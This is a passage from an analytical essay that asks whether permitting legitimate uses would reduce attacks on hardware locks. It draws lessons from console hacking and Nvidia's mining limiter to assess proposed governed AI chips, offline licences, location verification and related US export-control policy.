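The invented rates from the earlier worked example give a rough answer. Suppose attackers would break an ordinary closed console at a rate of 0.75 per year, an average wait of 16 months, which is close to how long the closed consoles in the comparison lasted. Suppose also that developer mode removed a dominant group of hobbyists in mid-2016, cutting the rate by four-fifths from then on.

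| Assumption | Chance of lasting until March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary lock, developer mode has no effect | 0.01% |
| Ordinary lock, developer mode removes the dominant group | 4% |
| Lock ten times as hard to break, developer mode has no effect | 40% |
| Lock ten times as hard to break, developer mode removes the dominant group | 72% |

Developer mode alone is a poor explanation for the Xbox One's record because it came so late. Even if it had ended every attack in 2016, an ordinary console would have had only a 15 percent chance of remaining unhacked until then. A much harder lock could alone explain the whole record. In this calculation, a lack of interest from the start would have the same effect, since it would also lower the rate of successful attacks.

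Developer mode may still have helped. Someone who accepts that the lock was ten times as hard, and who starts out 50 percent confident that developer mode removed the dominant group, should end up about 64 percent confident. That is a small increase for such a long record, and it depends on a generous guess about how many skilled hobbyists the mode could satisfy.

The best direct evidence for the guess comes from Windows Central. *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* reported that parts of the community had often seen hacking the console as unnecessary because developer mode already existed. Steil would have expected that reaction. But his argument depends on people who could have hacked the Xbox One choosing not to because of developer mode, and no such person seems to have come forward.

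## Would permitting legitimate uses protect governed AI chips?

The lock on a console protects its maker's income from games. Some researchers and legislators want locks on AI chips to enforce rules about who may use large amounts of computing power and where. A governed AI chip has built-in functions that report, limit or set conditions on its use under a rule or licence. Some people would certainly try to break one, so it might help to follow Steil's advice and find out what the attackers want, then give each group whatever does no harm.

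The people who design these chips don't seem to have considered this. Two reports from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, come closest to discussing consoles. Both point out that similar mechanisms already stop people from installing unauthorised apps on iPhones and help prevent cheating in multiplayer games (CNAS, January 2024; CNAS, December 2024). The iPhone is an awkward precedent, since Hotz had hacked it. None of this work seems to mention OtherOS, so applying Steil's argument to AI chips is an untested extrapolation from consoles.

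### How a governed chip would work

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these controls rely on officials being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and notice if somebody diverts it through a third country. The controls provide no way to do either.

Location verification is meant to help with this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply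 to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. The result is usually precise enough only to identify a country, and the method depends on the key staying inside the chip.

Another idea is to limit how much computation an owner can use to train one AI model. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that found Nvidia's H100 already counts its own arithmetic operations. But Nvidia built those counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a limit that owners want to defeat. Similarly, Lu got much of his access to the Vita through a debugger that Sony had left accessible.

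The limit also has to stop an owner from splitting one large training run into several small ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests delaying data from outside, perhaps by three months, unless an auditor has confirmed its origin. If the limit were 10^26 operations, someone who wanted to reach 10^27 would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. But the same delay could affect an owner who only wanted to load and adapt a model someone else had trained.

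An offline licence is a file, signed by some authority, that lets a chip run for a set time or do a set amount of work. When it runs out, the chip stops or slows down until the owner loads a new one. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can deliver the file by any means. Petrie and colleagues call this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, since an owner could block a stop signal. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), an earlier paper by Petrie, estimated that some existing chips could support such licences within a year through new firmware. Petrie acknowledged in the paper that this would leave them open to physical attack.

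The most ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, could do all of these things. It seals the AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which monitors the data going in and out. This guarantee processor can prove facts about the chip's work to outsiders without revealing the details, and can enforce rules. If somebody opens the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. The rules are in firmware, so the authorities can change them later. The processor could block the chip if its owner went more than, say, three months without an update.

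Much of this doesn't exist yet. Ansari judges that reliable counting on the chip still needs research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the chips would take another four years to become common. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that ordinary computers already use many of the necessary components, but that protecting them against tampering needs more work. Petrie and Aarne think national governments could probably defeat even the best enclosures available now.

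### What Congress and Nvidia are doing

The proposals closest to adoption would only check where chips are. Legislators introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chips from being smuggled to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Democratic congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

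The bill would not necessarily require any new lock, because the Commerce Department could choose among inspections, statements from companies and timed signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger without legal training, objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", so an owner who knew the date could move chips beforehand.

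By early December, Congress was considering adding the bill to its annual defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. The Commerce Department was also acting, and Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) reported on a new interim rule in November.

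Nvidia has location software called Fleet Intelligence, which uses data from servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for neoclouds (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said the software already covered more than 100,000 chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, noted that the new compliance measures particularly affect partners with business in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

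### Who would attack a governed chip?

Petrie and Aarne consider three kinds of attacker. AI companies might secretly exceed a domestic limit, probably with only a few trusted employees because others might report them. Governments might cheat on a treaty in secret with hundreds of specialists, or break it openly with thousands. Outside thieves might try to steal an AI model from the chip. None of these attackers resembles fail0verflow, and Petrie and Aarne don't discuss attacks by hobbyists, academics or repairers, although people like them did much of the early work on consoles.

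A longer list might look like this. The last two columns are judgements, since hardly anybody has yet had a governed chip to attack.

| Attacker | Aim | What someone could safely grant | Would the attack stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smugglers and their customers | Use chips in a forbidden country | Nothing relevant | No |
| Governments | Escape limits that their rivals support | Privacy, a share in control of the rules | Sometimes |
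| AI companies | Train larger models than the rules permit | Quick licences for approved work | Not if they want more than the limit |
| Owners who fear spying or shutdown | Keep control of their property | Firmware they can inspect, limited reporting | Often |
| Researchers and hobbyists | Study the chip, run small projects | Documentation, test chips, small clusters without limits | Sometimes |
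| Repairers and second-hand buyers | Keep chips working | Approved repairs, licences that pass to a new owner | Often |

Money would be a much stronger motive for attacking AI chips than for attacking consoles. Chen wanted hacking an Xbox One to cost more than $600. If an AI chip earned $2 an hour, or about $17,500 a year, a rule that halved its output would cost the owner of 1,000 chips nearly $9 million a year. That owner could hire people to attack the chips instead of waiting for a hobbyist to do it.

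Hobbyists also have less reason to attack AI chips than consoles. AI chips already run Linux software and nearly any program their owners write, which is most of what Sony's customers wanted from OtherOS. Permitting legitimate uses would therefore mostly mean preserving freedoms that owners already have. Few individuals own data-centre chips, though that may change as old ones are sold second-hand.

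### Which harmless uses could designers permit?

Petrie and colleagues propose a "baseline ruleset", which is similar to Steil's idea and which they compare to a bill of rights. It would list computations that a chip always allows, even after its licence has expired. Its purpose is to limit the power of whoever issues the licences, and they don't claim that it would reduce attacks.

One option is to exempt small groups of chips from the restrictions. Restricting them would achieve little, because anyone planning a small computation can find ordinary hardware for it. The exemption would also satisfy most academics and hobbyists. However, someone could secretly join supposedly separate groups of chips, which Petrie and Aarne list as a possible attack. The guarantee processor would therefore have to check that each group was small and had only a slow connection to the outside.

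The authorities could also permanently approve particular workloads, such as a common scientific simulation or a well-known AI model with its safeguards in place. An owner who only ran approved models would never need a licence. But someone might discover years later that an approved model was more dangerous than it had seemed. A chip also can't detect how people will use its results, such as whether an owner searching a program for security flaws means to fix them or exploit them.

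Privacy looks easier to grant. In one design, the chip contacts the trusted computer anonymously, works out its own location, and proves only that it is in a permitted area. The authority would learn much less about the owner and could not single out one chip by refusing to answer it. Chips could also accept answers from computers run by several governments, so no single government could disable them by switching off its own computers.

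Owners could also inspect the firmware. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor's design to be open, with outside experts comparing randomly chosen chips against the published plans. Sony, by contrast, relied partly on keeping attackers from reading the PlayStation 3's code. An owner who can read the firmware has less reason to break the chip just to find out what it reports. But publishing the design also lets attackers study it.

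Repair would be harder to accommodate. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report that training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. Someone will need to reach failed parts often, but an enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it. An attacker could also disguise tampering as maintenance. The designers suggest including spare chips inside the enclosure, or letting people open it only under a strict procedure.

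### Would smugglers use other people's discoveries?

Something like this has already happened with Nvidia's RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Nvidia's drivers prevented the card from exchanging data directly with other cards, a capability Nvidia reserved for its data-centre products. Tiny Corp, a startup that builds AI computers, wanted this feature, and in 2024 it published altered drivers that enabled it. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) warned that these drivers could make unofficial AI data centres in China more effective, because people there were reportedly using the same cards.

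Tiny Corp's founder, George Hotz, wanted to do more with hardware that people already owned, as he had with the PlayStation 3, and he again published something that others could use for a purpose he had not chosen. Nvidia could have satisfied Tiny Corp and removed the reason for the altered drivers by enabling the feature on consumer cards, but that would also have given the feature directly to the unofficial data centres. Sony could permit Linux without permitting copied games, whereas here the harmless use and the worrying one needed the same feature.

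The case also shows how an opening can help attackers. Tiny Corp based its drivers on source code that Nvidia had published in 2022 for its Linux users.

Whether smugglers need this kind of help depends on the type of attack. They must repeat a physical attack on each chip. If that cost $2,000 per chip, including failures, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would spend $20 million. A firmware exploit, once published, might cost almost nothing to repeat. Hobbyists and academics usually publish the flaws they find, while a government has good reason to keep them secret. Even a few independent researchers could therefore matter a lot to smugglers, though much less to a government that can find its own flaws.

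Researchers who got what they wanted might still keep looking for flaws. Gaasedelen attacked the Xbox One because it was difficult, and a chip designed to resist governments would probably appeal to people like him. A company could at least give them an approved way to attack its chips. Petrie and Aarne cite a contest in which Raspberry Pi, which makes cheap hobbyist computers, paid people to break the security of one of its own chips. Several people succeeded, and the company published the results.

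### How much would an opening have to achieve?

The earlier formula shows how much an opening could help the remaining attackers before that help cancelled the benefit of satisfying the others.

| Share of effort that would stop | Largest tolerable help to the other attackers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

The original Xbox may have been near the bottom of this table, but a governed AI chip is probably nearer the top, because smugglers and governments would be trying to defeat it. If so, even an opening that helped attackers only slightly would cancel the benefit of permitting legitimate uses.

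A permanent baseline ruleset is a particularly risky opening for attackers. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could reliably fix its mistakes later, because an owner could refuse the update and keep the old rules. Microsoft could not repair the Xbox One's boot ROM either, but that was a small program with a single function, while a baseline ruleset might have to judge the size of a cluster or recognise an approved AI model.

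Microsoft's developer mode suggests a safer arrangement, since it never ran the owner's programs alongside retail games. A governed chip might similarly have to restart and erase its memory before switching between unrestricted small jobs and licensed large ones. That could keep an unrestricted job from reading a model or key left over from licensed work. Somebody could still use the unrestricted mode to look for flaws, as hackers did on the Xbox One.

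Governments also have a defence that console makers lacked, because officials can inspect data centres, while Microsoft couldn't inspect people's homes. Ansari argues that governed chips should therefore make tampering evident, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, but need not be impossible to break. An AI company with a working exploit would still have to hide it from inspectors and its own staff. Inspections help much less against smugglers, because inspectors don't know where the smuggled chips are.

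### Nvidia's limit on mining

In February 2021 Nvidia restricted a lawful use of its graphics cards. People mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many cards that gamers faced a shortage, so Nvidia designed its new RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. A company spokesman said that a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the firmware prevented anyone from removing the limit.

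The limit failed within weeks because Nvidia published a test driver in March that accidentally left it out in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver and later added similar limits to other cards. That summer, the makers of one mining program found a way to recover about 70 percent of the normal speed. In May 2022, about 14 months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the restricted cards.

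The limiter had to recognise a forbidden computation from its behaviour, and the mining programs avoided triggering the limiter. Some governed chips would face the same difficulty. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in a cooperative setting, but nobody had systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Petrie and Aarne expect that an owner who doesn't mind being detected could keep altering a forbidden program until the chip ran it.

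When Nvidia announced the limit, it also offered miners an alternative, a separate line of mining cards called CMP. These had no video outputs, so miners could not easily resell them to gamers. Like Sony's Net Yaroze, they left the ordinary product restricted, and many miners still wanted ordinary cards.

*Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested whether a discarded CMP model, the CMP 170HX, could run AI software, partly to relieve shortages caused by American export restrictions. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of mining cards faced obsolescence. Cards that Nvidia had sold for a harmless use, cryptocurrency mining, might therefore help people get around those restrictions.

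In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and stole company data. It demanded that Nvidia remove the mining limit from its cards, and threatened to publish confidential hardware files. It later demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source. Lapsus$ published some of the stolen material, including old certificates for signing code, which other criminals soon used to make malware look legitimate.

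This seems to support Steil only weakly. A restriction on a lawful use became the stated reason for an attack that did wider damage, but Nvidia would probably have been an attractive target anyway. Lapsus$ also broke into Samsung, Microsoft and Okta around that time, and none of them had limited mining. The group was also trying to sell its own method of defeating the limit, and the demand may have been a way to win sympathy from miners and gamers.

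NiceHash and the makers of the mining programs are better evidence. They worked for more than a year to get around Nvidia's limit on mining, a lawful use, and would have had no reason to do so without the limit. But their motive was money, and Steil was mostly thinking of hobbyists. The grievance ended when Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and Nvidia reportedly dropped the limit soon afterwards.

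### Taking a permitted use away

American rules on AI chips have changed repeatedly. Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that it could no longer export its A100 and H100 chips to China, and in April 2025 the government restricted the weaker H20 as well. These decisions affected future sales, like Sony's decision to leave OtherOS out of the Slim. But licences and compulsory updates would let a government change the terms on chips that people already own, as Sony did with update 3.21.

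Owners might resent losing a permitted use less if they knew when they bought the chip that this could happen. Sony had promised not to disable OtherOS, whereas an owner with a three-month licence would know that the next one may have different terms. But a company that has built a data centre around a particular use would still lose a lot of money if the authority stopped permitting it, and would have an unusually strong reason to look for an exploit.

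A permanent guarantee would solve this problem, and owners would value it mainly because the authority could not withdraw it. That would also make it dangerous, since the authority could not respond to an attack as Sony did when it withdrew OtherOS.

Petrie and Aarne describe an update system that might offer a compromise, though they don't suggest it for this purpose. Several governments or organisations would each hold a signing key, and the chip would accept a change only if enough of them had signed it. Important changes could need more signatures than minor ones. Withdrawing a permitted use could require agreement from nearly all the key holders, including a body that represented owners. They could still remove a use that had become a serious security problem, but no company could remove one on its own the way Sony removed OtherOS.

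### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in August with a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He said Nvidia's chips had none of these and never should, because hidden controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". He accepted features that let people find or wipe a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them.

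A mechanism for restricting AI chips could itself be attacked. A console's lock could annoy its owner, but an attacker gained little by controlling it. Somebody who stole the key for issuing chip licences could threaten to stop every data centre that depended on them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which broadly favours using chips to regulate AI, also warned that remote enforcement could create significant security problems. It said such mechanisms might be worth having only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

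A few days after Nvidia's post, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster still called the H20 unsafe and said that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. In the United States, supporters of location checks replied that a chip can report its location without anyone being able to turn it off. This is a good answer for the Chip Security Act but a weaker one for offline licences. Petrie and colleagues openly describe such a licence as an off-switch if the chip needs the licence for general use.

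FlexHEG's designers have tried to reduce the danger by separating the mechanism that destroys the chip after tampering from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Owners could also use the device only to prove facts about their work, not to enforce rules. Attackers would then have no licence system to take over, though they could still try to forge the proofs.

Reber's distinction between what an owner chooses and what someone else imposes fits Nvidia's own software less well than it used to. Fleet Intelligence was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025. A year later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. A provider could presumably refuse and keep its chips running, much as PlayStation 3 owners could refuse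 update 3.21 if they were willing to lose access to the PlayStation Network.

### Is it worth permitting these uses?

The best argument for permitting legitimate uses is that it would avoid making unnecessary enemies while giving up little. Most owners would never come near a limit on training very large models, so a rule that left small clusters alone and revealed little about their owners' work would hardly affect them. If the rule also dissuaded a few talented researchers from publishing a firmware exploit, people fighting smuggling could avoid having to deal with thousands of unlocked chips. Researchers who trusted the system might report its flaws, as Bad Update's developer did with the Xbox 360.

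The argument against permitting legitimate uses is that the most dangerous attackers want exactly what the rule forbids. A government that wants to train a more powerful model than its rivals won't settle for permission to run small ones, and smugglers won't stop because an academic can inspect the firmware. Both can pay for expertise, and Hajhamid's work on the Switch 2 suggests that AI is making that expertise easier to obtain. The designers might give every attacker a permanent way around the restrictions in order to satisfy a minority of them.

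These arguments support some permissions more strongly than others. Permissions for privacy and repair give honest owners something they need without requiring a chip to run anything its normal rules would block. The designers could also offer most of these permissions without promising never to change the firmware. A permanently unrestricted mode is much harder to justify as a security measure, because it would have to keep away a large share of skilled attackers to make up for flaws that nobody could fix.
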